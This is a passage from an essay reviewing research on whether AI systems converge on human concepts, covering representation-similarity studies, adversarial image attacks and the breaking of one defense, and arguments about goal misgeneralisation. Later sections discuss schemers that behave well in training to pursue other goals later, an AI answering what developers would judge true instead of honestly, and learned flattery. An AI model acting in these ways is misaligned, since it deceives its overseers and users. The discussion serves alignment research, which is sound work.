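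Their remedy is to shuffle the pairs. They match each image with a random caption, apply the same shuffle to every layer, and repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best combination of layers. Many shuffles give a range of scores that arise by luck. They take the threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, and convert the real score *s* to

$$\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

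or to zero if *s* is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the original 1,024 items. The correlation between a language model's CKA score and its ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For the neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to distances between close items showed no agreement after correction. The corrected scores therefore show agreement about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are, even locally. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic version and compatible with it.

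### Shared relations and shared distances

Comparing CKA with the neighbour score mixes up two differences, because CKA is global and uses distances, while the neighbour score is local and ignores them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two by adding a global measure that ignores distances. This measure counts the links shared by two networks' minimum spanning trees, each of which connects all the items using the smallest possible total length.

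After the same correction, tree overlap generally rose with model size, much as neighbour overlap did. You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the networks. At one setting, where a 10% difference in length cuts a link's weight by about 60%, the neighbour score kept 39% of its original value and the tree score kept 35%. Stricter settings also flattened the rise with model size. They conclude that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those items are.

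The evidence for the global part of that conclusion is weak. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models, so tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as the neighbour score. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but there is no established trend with size.

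Shi and colleagues also question whether Gröger and colleagues' correction ruled out global convergence. The correction's threshold depends on the layer with the highest chance score, which may not be the layer where two networks agree best. In one family of language models, LLaMA-1, the correction changed the CKA trend from rising (0.68) to falling (−0.85), on a scale from −1 to 1. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. LLaMA-1 had only three sizes, though, so its trends could easily be due to chance.

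Preprocessing can matter as much as the correction. In another family, BLOOMZ, both CKA and neighbour overlap at middle depth rose with model size when Shi and colleagues clipped extreme values, as the original study had done, but fell without clipping. Networks do seem to agree on neighbours more than expected by chance, since all 204 model pairs passed that test. It is less certain that agreement grows with size, and whether overall geometry converges is still open.

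### How fine the agreement is

With only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very near. A photograph of a car may have another car as its neighbour because the set contains nothing closer. In a set of millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the neighbours don't match even though both are sensible.

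Koepke and colleagues tested this by enlarging the set to 15 million items. The overlap between image and text models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, still thousands of times the chance level, while the overlap between models with the same type of input stayed stable. They conclude that image and text models agree on broad categories but arrange the details within each category differently.

Shi and colleagues point out that the overlap falls partly because ten neighbours among millions cover a much smaller region than ten among a thousand. If the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the set, the overlap hardly changes. But scale doesn't explain why the overlap falls less for some pairs of networks than for others. With *k* fixed at ten, each doubling of the set would halve an overlap due purely to chance. Shi and colleagues found that each doubling cut the typical overlap by about a third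 for a vision model and a language model, by about 14% for two vision models, and by under 1% for two copies of one language model trained from different random starting points.

The type of input therefore has a large effect on how finely two networks agree. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that newer language models continue to align better with vision models as they improve, provided the captions are clean and informative, but still align much less than models with the same type of input do. For premise 2, the relevant comparison depends on the AI's inputs. A system that learns from much the same text and images as another should agree with it in more detail than one that learns from unfamiliar instruments.

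Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a possible explanation for why networks might share neighbours but not distances. They suggest that a network represents each object as a sum of a few attributes, such as "animal", "furry" and "indoors". In their model, an object's attributes are facts about the object, so they are the same for every network, but the weight of each attribute and the direction that represents it vary with architecture and training. Objects with many attributes in common will therefore be neighbours in any good network, though the distances between them will differ from one network to the next.

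To test this, they used sparse autoencoders, which Kirchner also used to extract features in his test of condensation. The extracted features often matched across image and text models better than the raw representations did. This is some evidence that learners share separate concepts, not just an overall resemblance. But the yes-or-no list of attributes is an assumption of the model, so the result doesn't show that the world divides into yes-or-no attributes. They also dispute Gröger and colleagues' explanation of the width effect, arguing that real representations are too structured to compare with random noise, and that wider networks may score higher because they have room to keep their attributes more distinct.

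### Networks trained to predict what happens next

Most of these experiments used networks that classify images or predict text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined networks trained to predict the next state of a simulated environment. The five environments included mazes, pushing tasks and a flexible rope. Each system had a fixed vision network that turned camera images into features, and a predictor that learned how an action would change those features. The predictors all had the same design, but the vision networks had been trained in different ways.

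After one round of training, the predictors were usually less similar to each other than the vision networks feeding them were, so they weren't simply passing on an existing resemblance. By the tenth round, their similarity had often recovered. Most predictors weren't becoming more like their own vision networks again, which suggests that learning to predict was moving them towards a common structure.

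One predictor's representations differed from the others'. Its features came from ResNet, an older kind of vision network, while the others used transformers, the design behind most current AI. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture. But the ResNet system was also the worst planner in four of the five environments, succeeding 26% of the time on the pushing task, compared with 68% to 90% for the others. Its representations may have differed because it was a poor world model, as the Platonic hypothesis would predict. The experiment can't separate these explanations, although Li and colleagues note that similarity was partly independent of planning skill.

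They also stitched predictors together, joining part of one to part of another and training only a small adapter between them. Several of the combined systems could still plan well. This is better evidence than a similarity score, because the second part had to use what the first part produced. The adapter can convert between formats, though, so the two parts needn't have used the same one.

Researchers still dispute whether convergence like this can be proved. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove that two networks trained to relate pairs of views of the same world learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their pairs relate the same underlying states. A reply, *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026), argues that one such proof is vacuous. In any case,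 the condition is hard to meet, since separately trained systems rarely learn from matching pairs.

### Before and after the decision point

A score for the best-matching pair of layers doesn't show whether two networks agree in their other layers. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, asked whether language models agree in the same way at every stage of answering a question. They used 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (a network's adjustable numbers), and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The main results come from the 14 smaller models, which make 91 pairs.

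For each problem, they recorded every layer's activity at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the prompt. They then trained a probe, a simple detector, to predict from a layer's activity whether the model would answer correctly. They called the first layer at which the probe beat chance the "decision point". The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs.

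The drop is large but hard to interpret. The decision point is where a probe can first predict success, which may not be where the model's answer is determined. Elsewhere in the paper, Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 for the layers after the decision point. They don't explain the discrepancy, and they report the drop only in CKA, without the shuffling correction.

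They also found that models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). In mathematics the pattern was reversed, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. They suggest that models spread their attention widely over a problem they can't solve, which reduces the differences between them, while arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike. The attention measurements fit the first part of this explanation, but they acknowledge that the second part is a guess made after seeing the results.

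Most surprisingly, Usama and Chang found that untrained networks, with random parameters, were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Neighbour overlap showed the same pattern, so the effect of width on CKA can't fully explain this. They infer that training makes models diverge from a common starting point set by their architecture.

This result doesn't refute convergence, because untrained networks can be alike for a trivial reason. Their attention is probably spread almost evenly, which would make each network's activity roughly an average over the words of the prompt. Any two such averages will be similar for problems that share many words. Training replaces this crude resemblance with something more useful, and the Platonic hypothesis is about how trained networks compare as they improve. The result does show that a high CKA score alone is not evidence of shared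 knowledge.

Different models represent the input similarly in their early layers but differ in how they use it in their late layers. Usama and Chang compare this to mammals, whose early visual processing is similar across species but whose planning and movement differ. The contrast looks a little like the one between beliefs and goals, but late layers are not the same as goals, because they contain whatever the network needs to produce its next token, while a goal could depend on any layer or on all of them.

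Differences in output format could produce a gap like this between models with identical goals. Two models may agree that the answer is B, yet one begins its reply with "B" and the other with "The". They may also divide words into tokens differently. Doshi and colleagues theorize that similarity peaks in the middle layers and falls towards the output because the network has to return to the words of a particular language. The late layers of their networks diverged even though all the networks had the same objective, next-token prediction. When Usama and Chang told models to reason step by step, which may make the replies more alike in form, the gap shrank from 0.60 to 0.52. Format may therefore account for part of the gap, though this test leaves most of it unexplained.

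The 14 models in the experiment also had no known differences in goals, since all of them had learned to predict text and then to follow instructions. A more direct test would be to train models with the same vocabulary and answer format towards different goals, then see where their layers diverge.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. For example, a heating controller's internal activity might reveal the hour of the day even if none of its decisions depended on the hour. To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to remove or change it and see whether the output changes.

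Usama and Chang did both for information about correctness. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, about three percentage points better than the 62.9% they would have got by always guessing the more common outcome. They don't explain how they applied the probe to a model with layers of a different width, which would normally require some translation between the two.

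They then removed the part of each model's activity that the probe relied on, and only 1.5% of answers changed. That test used the five problems that all 14 models had solved, which gives at most 70 answers, so 1.5% is about one answer. A larger test, on problems that at least ten models had solved, changed 5.5% of answers on average across eight models.

Usama and Chang conclude that the models share information about correctness but barely use it. Another possible explanation is that the probe hardly beat guessing, so it found little information, and removing that information should have little effect. A model can solve a problem without knowing whether it will succeed. We can infer little from this result about facts that an answer depends on, such as which of two objects is heavier. The method also removes only information stored in a linear form, so a model might have used the same information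 in another form.

Similarity scores have the same limitation as probes. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect it to a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. An internal state might become active whenever a dog is in view, and sometimes when a horse is in view in poor light. That state could represent dogs and occasionally be wrong, or represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and always be right. Correlation with the input can't settle which, and two networks that share the state would get the same similarity score either way. Landau and Keren argue that the answer depends on what later parts of the system do with the state, which researchers can learn only by tracing its effects inside each network.

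## Whether the shared concepts are human ones

Premise 3 says that human concepts are among those that learners converge on. It is false if networks agree with one another but divide up the world differently from people. Networks might also agree with people only because people took the photographs and wrote the text that the networks learned from. In that case, the premise could be true of today's AI but false of a system that learns from something else.

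### Natural and convergent concepts

The 2026 post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes that learners come to share concepts in the way that convergent evolution produces similar animals, because similar pressures and surroundings lead them to similar solutions. Sharks and dolphins, for example, had very different-looking ancestors but evolved much the same shape, because both need to swim fast without wasting energy and the same laws govern how water flows around them. Such solutions also depend on what the learner starts with. The shark's shape requires a backbone, which evolved only once, and squid and octopuses, which hunt in the same water without one, look nothing like sharks.

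The main pressure in the post is compression. Treating an apple as one object, for example, can replace the roughly 10<sup>25</sup> degrees of freedom of its atoms with a handful of variables, such as position and momentum. Computation costs every physical system something, so every learner gains from the saving. How far two learners converge then depends on what else they share. The post illustrates this with aliens who land on Earth:

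| What the aliens share with people | Concepts they should also share |
|---|---|
| The same physics | Arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects, causal structure |
| Also a similar size and way of life | Solids, liquids, containers, paths, tools |
| Also human data, or a study of Earth | Apples, chairs, money, smiles, promises |

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the more ambitious claim that learners converge on the same concepts because those concepts exist in the world and all the learners find them. If concepts are only convergent, learners agree because they are under similar pressures, and a change of architecture, data or training could end the agreement. Most of the evidence so far is agreement between similar systems, which fits both views.

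One commenter on the post argued that the relevant pressures are nearly universal, since any agent needs to predict well and to save time and memory. The commenter added that if agents had to share much more than this, the natural abstraction hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting. In another reply to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a commenter pointed out that wings keep evolving because physical laws limit how anything can fly, so convergence among learners and structure in the world may be two aspects of the same phenomenon.

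That seems right about wings, but physics requires only that a wing produce lift, so it can be made of feathers or skin. Similarly, the world might determine part of a concept, while the rest depends on the learner. Researchers can try to separate the two by changing the learner and checking which concepts it still forms.

### Comparing networks with people

Psychologists study people's concepts of objects by showing them three pictures at a time and asking which is the odd one out. Over many trials, the choices reveal which properties people use to judge similarity. *BrainFLORA* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who used millions of such choices to place 1,854 kinds of object in a space of 66 dimensions, and found significant correspondences between people and networks. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions behind human judgments.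 Many learners might find a use for some of these, such as "metallic or artificial" or "long or thin", but it is harder to see why a learner that knew nothing of human society would arrive at others, such as "feminine (stereotypical)".

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for the dimensions that networks share and asked people what they meant. They gave 162 vision networks the same 22,248 photographs, 12 of each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each network they computed a similarity table *S* from the second-to-last layer and approximated it as

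$$S \approx WW^{\mathsf T}$$

*W* has a row for each photograph, a column for each of 50 dimensions, and no negative entries. One column might have high values for all the animal photographs. Each network's dimensions were then matched one to one with every other network's, and each dimension was scored on how consistently it reappeared, from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match in every other network.

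Volunteers judged whether the 64 photographs that scored highest on a dimension had anything in common. They found no pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, but in only 4% of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% grouped photographs by a kind of object or another meaningful concept, sometimes combined with appearance. So the dimensions that recur across networks are mostly ones that people can recognise, as premise 3 predicts.

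The shared dimensions are only part of each network. Removing an unshared dimension damaged the reconstruction of a network's similarity table about as much as removing a shared one, so someone who translated only the recognisable dimensions would miss much of how the network compares objects. The sharing is also incomplete. The highest score was 0.54, while repeated runs on a single network typically reached about 0.84.

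Networks with more shared dimensions were also better at predicting human odd-one-out choices (a correlation of 0.76) and activity in the part of the macaque brain that handles object recognition (0.74). When Mahner and colleagues split each network's dimensions in half, the more shared half predicted 42% of the human choices and the less shared half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The advantage may be small because networks have many of the concepts people use but give them different weights.

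A network's size, accuracy and architecture had no reliable effect on how widely its dimensions were shared. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) likewise reports that studies have found no training method that brings networks significantly closer to people than the others. The training task did matter in one comparison by Mahner and colleagues of networks with the same design and training images. Networks trained to recognise objects and scenes had more in common with the other 161 networks than those trained on tasks such as removing noise from an image. This fits the convergent view, because the compared networks differed only in what training rewarded.

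Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their networks were mostly built for tasks people find useful, and that their photographs show everyday objects. The result therefore can't show which concepts come from the world and which come from human photographs.

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of one network from scratch on 10 million images each. One copy learned from everyday pictures, such as Instagram posts and street views, another from satellite images, and the third from microscope images of cells. They measured how well each network's activity predicted brain recordings from people looking at pictures. The type of image, the amount of training and the size of the network all affected the match. It was best for the largest networks trained on the most human-centred images.

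This is evidence that a network's likeness to people depends partly on human data. But the volunteers in the scanner were looking at everyday scenes, which were unfamiliar to a network trained on cells. The network might have done worse for that reason, even if its concepts suited images of cells well. A fairer test would also scan people who had spent years looking at cells.

### Apples and toasters

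The main case in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* concerns image classifiers, which agree closely with people on ordinary photographs. An attacker can break that agreement with an adversarial example, an image altered very slightly in order to change the classifier's answer. Let *x* be a photograph of an apple, stored as a long list of colour values, and let δ be the change. The attacker searches for a δ that satisfies

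$$f(x+\delta)=\text{toaster}, \qquad \max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

The usual limit ε is 8/255, so no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. People can barely see the change and still call the picture an apple, but the classifier labels it a toaster with high confidence. So the classifier's concept of an apple matched the human one on the photographs people take, but not on all the images close to them.

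*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) notes that an attack designed for one network often fools others with different architectures but has no comparable effect on people. In these cases the networks respond like one another and unlike us, a possibility that similarity scores between networks can't rule out. Adversarial images do measurably fool people who see them only for a moment, so the contrast isn't absolute.

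Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspected that the way people see is part of the explanation. A person's eyes are always moving, so the brain receives images of the same object at different positions and degrees of blur, whereas a classifier usually gets one sharp image. They therefore gave a network four copies of each picture at once, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with random noise, small shifts and slight changes of contrast and colour. The network had already learned from ordinary photographs, and they trained it further on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard sets of small images with ten and a hundred categories respectively.

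They also made use of the network's earlier layers. When an attack made the final layer classify a dog as a car, probes on the middle layers still mostly indicated a dog. Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined the predictions of several layers, using a rule that stopped any one overconfident layer from deciding the result. Under a standard set of attacks, the networks classified this share of images correctly:

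| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions | 41% | 25% |
| Several resolutions and several layers | 53% | 46% |
| Three such networks combined | 72% | 48% |

For comparison, ten ordinary networks whose outputs were simply averaged scored about 0% at the same limit.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan raised the limit to 128/255, sixteen times the usual value, and searched for changes that would move an image into another category. To turn a cloud into a mountain, the search added a dark outline and reused the white of the cloud as snow. An elephant became a dinosaur by turning green and growing spikes, and a pear became two apples when an edge appeared down the middle. When the search started from plain grey, it produced recognisable pictures of the target. On an ordinary classifier, the same procedure produces patterns that look like noise. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*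 concludes that human-like concepts of mountains and elephants are convergent, but that this depends on an architecture that has to deal with several scales at once.

Later tests weaken that conclusion. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, showed that the original attacks had been too weak. An attack normally follows the slope of the network's error, and both the random noise and the rule for combining layers had made that slope misleading. They designed their attacks on a version that averaged the layers, and repeated each calculation to smooth out the randomness. They then used the resulting images against the full system. With the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel, the networks' accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

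Some of the successful changes were recognisable, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, but others were not. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network isn't necessarily robust just because it produces recognisable changes, though robust networks often do.

Training on several resolutions therefore seems to have brought the network's concepts broadly closer to human ones, while leaving many small mismatches that a better search could find. This result supports the post's claim that agreement on ordinary images can be superficial, but gives much less support to the idea that adding one human-like constraint makes the concepts match.

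In the dog example, probes on the middle layers still found the right answer because the attack wasn't aimed at those layers. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan aimed attacks at an earlier layer, the probe on that layer failed completely. The dog example therefore doesn't show that the human concept is intact in the middle layers and that only the final answer goes wrong.

### Different senses and different goals

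*Abstractions are not Natural*, a 2024 post, argues that it is nearly always possible to remove a concept by changing the learner, as we should expect if concepts depend on the learner. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue, however long it explores the same world as a system with a colour camera. A system with unlimited memory may not form concepts at all, because it can store a separate response to every situation.

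In the post's most careful example, two systems differ only in their goals. They play a game on a 6-by-6 grid of black and white squares. Both see the same grid, can move a cursor and flip squares, and must use short programs. The first scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The second scores points for white squares around the rim and black squares in the 4-by-4 centre. According to the post, the first will develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "centre". If two learners need similar senses, surroundings, pressures and goals before they share concepts, the natural abstraction hypothesis is close to the claim that identical systems think alike.

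Wentworth agreed in the comments that the systems must live in mostly the same environment, but rejected the other conditions. He said different senses make convergence harder but don't prevent it. People can't see infrared or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. He also denied that the systems need similar goals and pressures, and said that a failure to converge when these differ would be among the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. The goals and pressures do have to reward general-purpose abilities, and the system has to acquire those abilities. A capable system could in principle do without natural abstractions by simulating everything at the quantum level, but this would require vastly more computation or data.

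On this account, the grid game is too narrow to count as evidence, because a weak or specialised agent uses only some of the natural abstractions in its environment, and its goals affect which ones. Another commenter suggested putting both systems on the same board. Each would then have to predict the other's moves, so the system whose goal involves halves would also need the concepts of rim and centre.

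The answer is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a defender can attribute any failure to converge to a lack of general ability. Wentworth does make a prediction about weaker systems. If natural abstractions are discrete, as he expects, limited agents should use different selections from the same list. The evidence from the vision networks in Mahner and colleagues' experiment is ambiguous. Many dimensions recur, but even the most widely shared match imperfectly, and many others have no clear counterpart. The method can't recover features that a network stores in overlapping form, so the results could look this way even if the networks do draw on one list.

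### Scale and the observer

The gas in a box is the favourite example of a natural abstraction, but even its description depends partly on choices. A physicist calculates the entropy of a gas by counting the arrangements of molecules that look the same from outside. In classical physics, positions and speeds vary continuously, so the physicist must first divide them into cells. The laws of motion don't specify the cells, and observers with other instruments might group the arrangements differently.

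This objection works better against entropy than against temperature. For a fixed number of molecules, changing the size of the cells adds the same constant to the entropy of every state. Temperature depends on how entropy changes with energy, so it stays the same. The definition of a natural latent doesn't involve cells. The choice of which variables to group is a more serious problem, and it matters most for systems that, unlike a gas at rest, aren't in equilibrium.

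Concepts can also stop working when the scale changes. Treating light as straight rays is enough to design a simple lens. But where many rays bunch together, as in the bright curve at the bottom of a cup, the ray theory predicts infinite brightness, and physicists have to treat light as a wave. A learner that observed the world mainly at such scales might organise its knowledge around quantities that ordinary people never use.

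Current AI learns mostly from data recorded at human scale. Cameras record roughly the wavelengths people see, microphones record the range people hear, and people choose what to photograph or write about. Satellite images and medical scans add variety, but they also come from instruments that people designed. Combining these sources covers more of the world, but only as people measure it, so agreement among systems trained on them is weak evidence about learners in general.

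A network trained on human text and photographs is likely to contain many human concepts, whether they come from the world itself or from the human data. The difference may therefore not matter much for reading today's AI. It becomes important if developers start training systems mainly on simulations, unfamiliar instruments or the systems' own experiments. Many of the concepts should survive that change if they come from the world, but researchers could lose them if they come from the human data.

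### A concept under strong optimisation

Both views predict that a detector for an AI's concept of an apple will work on ordinary photographs. They come apart when something searches for the input that scores highest. Suppose we could write the AI's score for an input *x* as

$$s(x)=h(x)+e(x)$$

where *h* is how apple-like a person would judge it and *e* is the mismatch. On ordinary photographs *e* may be tiny. A search for the highest *s* has no reason to stay among ordinary photographs, though, and will go wherever a large *e* is easiest to obtain. The mismatch can then dominate the result, even if it was negligible in every earlier test.

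If the concept of an apple is natural in the strong sense, *e* should shrink as learners become more capable, because the AI and the person are both tracking the same thing in the world. The highest-scoring input should then look to people like an excellent apple. If the concept is only convergent, *e* can remain large wherever the shared pressures didn't make the two concepts agree. The label "apple" would then be accurate for the cases people had checked but misleading for those the search selected.

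Image classifiers have so far behaved more as the convergent view predicts. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported the weakness in everything from small networks to large ones such as CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Wentworth's reply about general-purpose abilities applies here too, since a classifier does only one narrow job. A better test would be whether, as more general systems improve, successful attacks on them become harder to find and easier for people to recognise.

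*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* is most concerned with the concept of goodness. Some people believe that training gave Claude Opus 3, one of Anthropic's language models, a general and possibly natural concept of good. If they are right, letting such a system make important decisions is less dangerous. But if the concept is only convergent, the model could agree with people about nearly every case they discuss, then disagree with them once it or a later training process optimises hard for what the model represents as good. The commenter who defended near-universal pressures doesn't expect them to help here, and guesses that "good" as humans understand it is not a natural abstraction.

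## Why training may leave a goal that no human concept fits

Premise 4 is that training constrains goals much less than prediction constrains world models. Premise 5 is that a goal shaped by a proxy may match no human concept. The usual argument for both premises starts from the number of goals consistent with the training data.

### Twenty-four untested situations

Suppose the situations an AI can meet differ only in ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the room is warm, whether the thermometer reads warm and whether the window is open. That gives 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 situations. Suppose also that the AI's goal is a rule that labels each situation good or bad. If training covers 1,000 of the situations, it fixes their labels, but the rule could still label each of the other 24 good or bad. So 2<sup>24</sup> rules, about 16.8 million, fit the training perfectly, and only one of them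 matches the designers' intended labels in every situation.

Training rarely covers close to 98% of the possible situations. Even if it did, with 30 features about 25 million situations would remain uncovered, and the number of rules that fit the training data would have more than seven million digits.

The same count applies to predictions. If the choice were between "the room will be warmer in an hour" and "the room won't be warmer in an hour" instead of "approve" and "disapprove", 16.8 million ways of predicting would also fit the training. Yet trained networks often predict well in situations that weren't in their training, so the count doesn't show that beliefs are bound to go wrong, and it can't show this for goals either. Premise 4 needs a difference between goals and beliefs, which the count alone doesn't provide.

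The most likely explanation for that difference is what happens after training. Suppose a heating controller meets one of the 24 situations, predicts that opening the window will warm the room, and then finds the room colder. Whatever its goal is, a correct rule about windows will help the controller achieve it. But suppose a situation satisfies the controller's goal and the designers would have disapproved of it. The controller brings that situation about, and everything happens as it predicted. Nothing it observes conflicts with its goal, and switching to a different goal would only make things worse by the standard of the current one.

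The theorem by Richens and colleagues formalizes part of this argument. An agent's competence at a wide enough range of goals determines its world model but not its preferences.

This reply does separate beliefs from goals, but only for an agent that keeps learning, and only for predictions the agent gets to check. The separation also depends on the goal. If a controller aims for whatever temperature the people in the house prefer, their preference is a fact about the world, and a complaint is evidence that the controller was wrong about it. Observation can then correct the controller's behaviour, much as it corrects a belief.

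Training can leave open even whether an AI answers honestly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers have the same reports but no measurements of sunshine, so they can't check its answers about sunshine against the truth. One possible agent gives its own best guess, while another gives the answer it predicts the developers would judge to be true. As long as the developers' judgments are right, the two agents give the same answers and earn the same reward.

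Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Both agents could have the same accurate world model. The theorem doesn't establish how likely each agent is, so training might still strongly favour one of them.

### What evolution selected for and what people want

Yudkowsky's main evidence that goals go wrong in practice is human evolution, which he considers the only known case of an optimising process producing general intelligence. In item 16 of his list on MIRI's website, he concludes from this that optimising hard for something simple doesn't produce minds that pursue it.

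Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, develop the analogy in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in an online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*. A squirrel that hid nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring would need concepts of winter, eating and mating. A bare urge to hide nuts requires none of these, so the urge evolved first. The human taste for sugar evolved in a similar way. For our ancestors, sweetness correlated with nutrition and nutrition correlated with having children, so a liking for sweet food was a proxy for a proxy. Soares says on the podcast Clearer Thinking that the small gap between what people pursued and what helped them grew large once they could make Oreos.

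The two authors think something similar has already happened in language models. The goals "do what helps the user" and "do what makes the user say it helped" fit the training data equally well, and models seem to have learned something closer to the second, which shows up as flattery.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the book, objects that this is more an extended metaphor than an argument, with no clearly stated premises and no theory that data could refute. Training also differs from natural selection, which has no intentions, because developers choose the training data, look at the results and train again when they dislike them. This makes them more like dog breeders, who have been fairly successful at getting the temperaments they want.

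The analogy still shows that an optimising process can miss its target by a long way, which gives some support to premise 4. It supports premise 5 much less, because the goals that evolution produced are mostly easy to name. People want sweet food, friends and love. We would expect humans to have words for their own goals, but the squirrel's urge is just as easy to describe. So is the beaver's, which is to plug holes where it hears running water. Beavers ignore a visible leak if someone has silenced it.

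### Are all the remaining rules equally likely?

The figure of 16.8 million makes a wrong goal look nearly certain only if every rule that fits is about equally likely. Belrose and Pope (2024) dispute that assumption in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They criticize an argument in a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about schemers, AIs that behave well in training so that they can pursue other goals later. According to this argument, many different goals could motivate scheming, but a non-scheming AI needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, so training should produce a schemer, other things being equal.

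Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to arithmetic. A network learned to add four-digit numbers after training on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. With 19,999 possible answers to each problem, about 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> rules fit all 992, and almost none of those rules gets even half of the other problems right. Training can also reach bad solutions. Other researchers deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data, and the parameters of these networks were often close to those of the good network that ordinary training finds. Since ordinary training still finds the good network, it must favour some solutions very heavily.

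The ten-feature example shows how much difference this can make. Every rule that fits the training is the designers' rule with some set of exceptions among the 24 untested situations. Suppose that each exception takes ten extra bits to specify, enough to pick out one situation from 1,024, and that each extra bit halves a rule's chance of being learned. The chance of the designers' rule is then

$$\frac{1}{(1+2^{-10})^{24}} \approx 0.977$$

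If all the rules were equally likely, it would be one in 16.8 million.

This matters for premise 5 as well as premise 4. Nearly all of the 16.8 million rules are arbitrary lists of, on average, about a dozen exceptions, which nobody could sum up in a phrase. Counting all the rules equally makes a goal that no human concept fits look like the normal result of training. A preference for short rules makes such goals rare, at least if rules that are short for a network are also short for people. Adversarial images suggest that this isn't always true.

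The calculation also assumes that no other short rule fits the training data as well as the designers' rule does. "The room is warm" and "the thermometer reads warm" disagree in 512 of the 1,024 situations, so training on any 1,000 of them would tell the two rules apart. Both rules can fit the training data only if it includes none of those 512 situations, as happens when the thermometer never fails. Training therefore leaves a simple proxy goal possible only if the data omit a whole kind of situation, and adding more examples of other kinds won't rule that goal out.

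In comments replying to Belrose and Pope, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger and others argued that a sound version of the counting argument counts the parameter settings a network could have, instead of the functions it could compute. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complex one, because the parameters a simple function doesn't need can take any value. This version correctly predicts that networks learn to add. But it no longer just counts goals, because its prediction depends on which goals are simple for a network to represent.

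In item 22, Yudkowsky says he thinks that a relatively simple core structure explains why intelligent systems work, and that nothing similar exists for good goals. If he is right, a preference for simplicity would help a learner find the truth about the world, because the world has simple laws. The same preference would lead it to the simplest goal that fits its training, which may not be the goal its designers intended.

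Another commenter raised a more serious problem. If an AI understands that training will change it when it answers badly, almost any goal gives it a reason to answer well, even a goal like making everything black. Good behaviour in training would then exclude few goals, instead of narrowing them to 16.8 million rules. The commenter accepted that simple game-playing agents can't scheme like this, and that counting arguments carry almost no weight if scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

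Belrose and Pope would reject this reply's assumption that an AI has a planner that could pursue any goal, with the goal stored separately. They think such a design would be hard to learn, and that goals are just a way of describing patterns of behaviour. An AI would learn many rules of thumb that apply in different situations, and people might or might not find a goal that sums them up. In their example, a hospital's planning system has a language model propose operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the system might tell staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, which "avoid lawsuits" doesn't describe very well even though that goal is written into the system.

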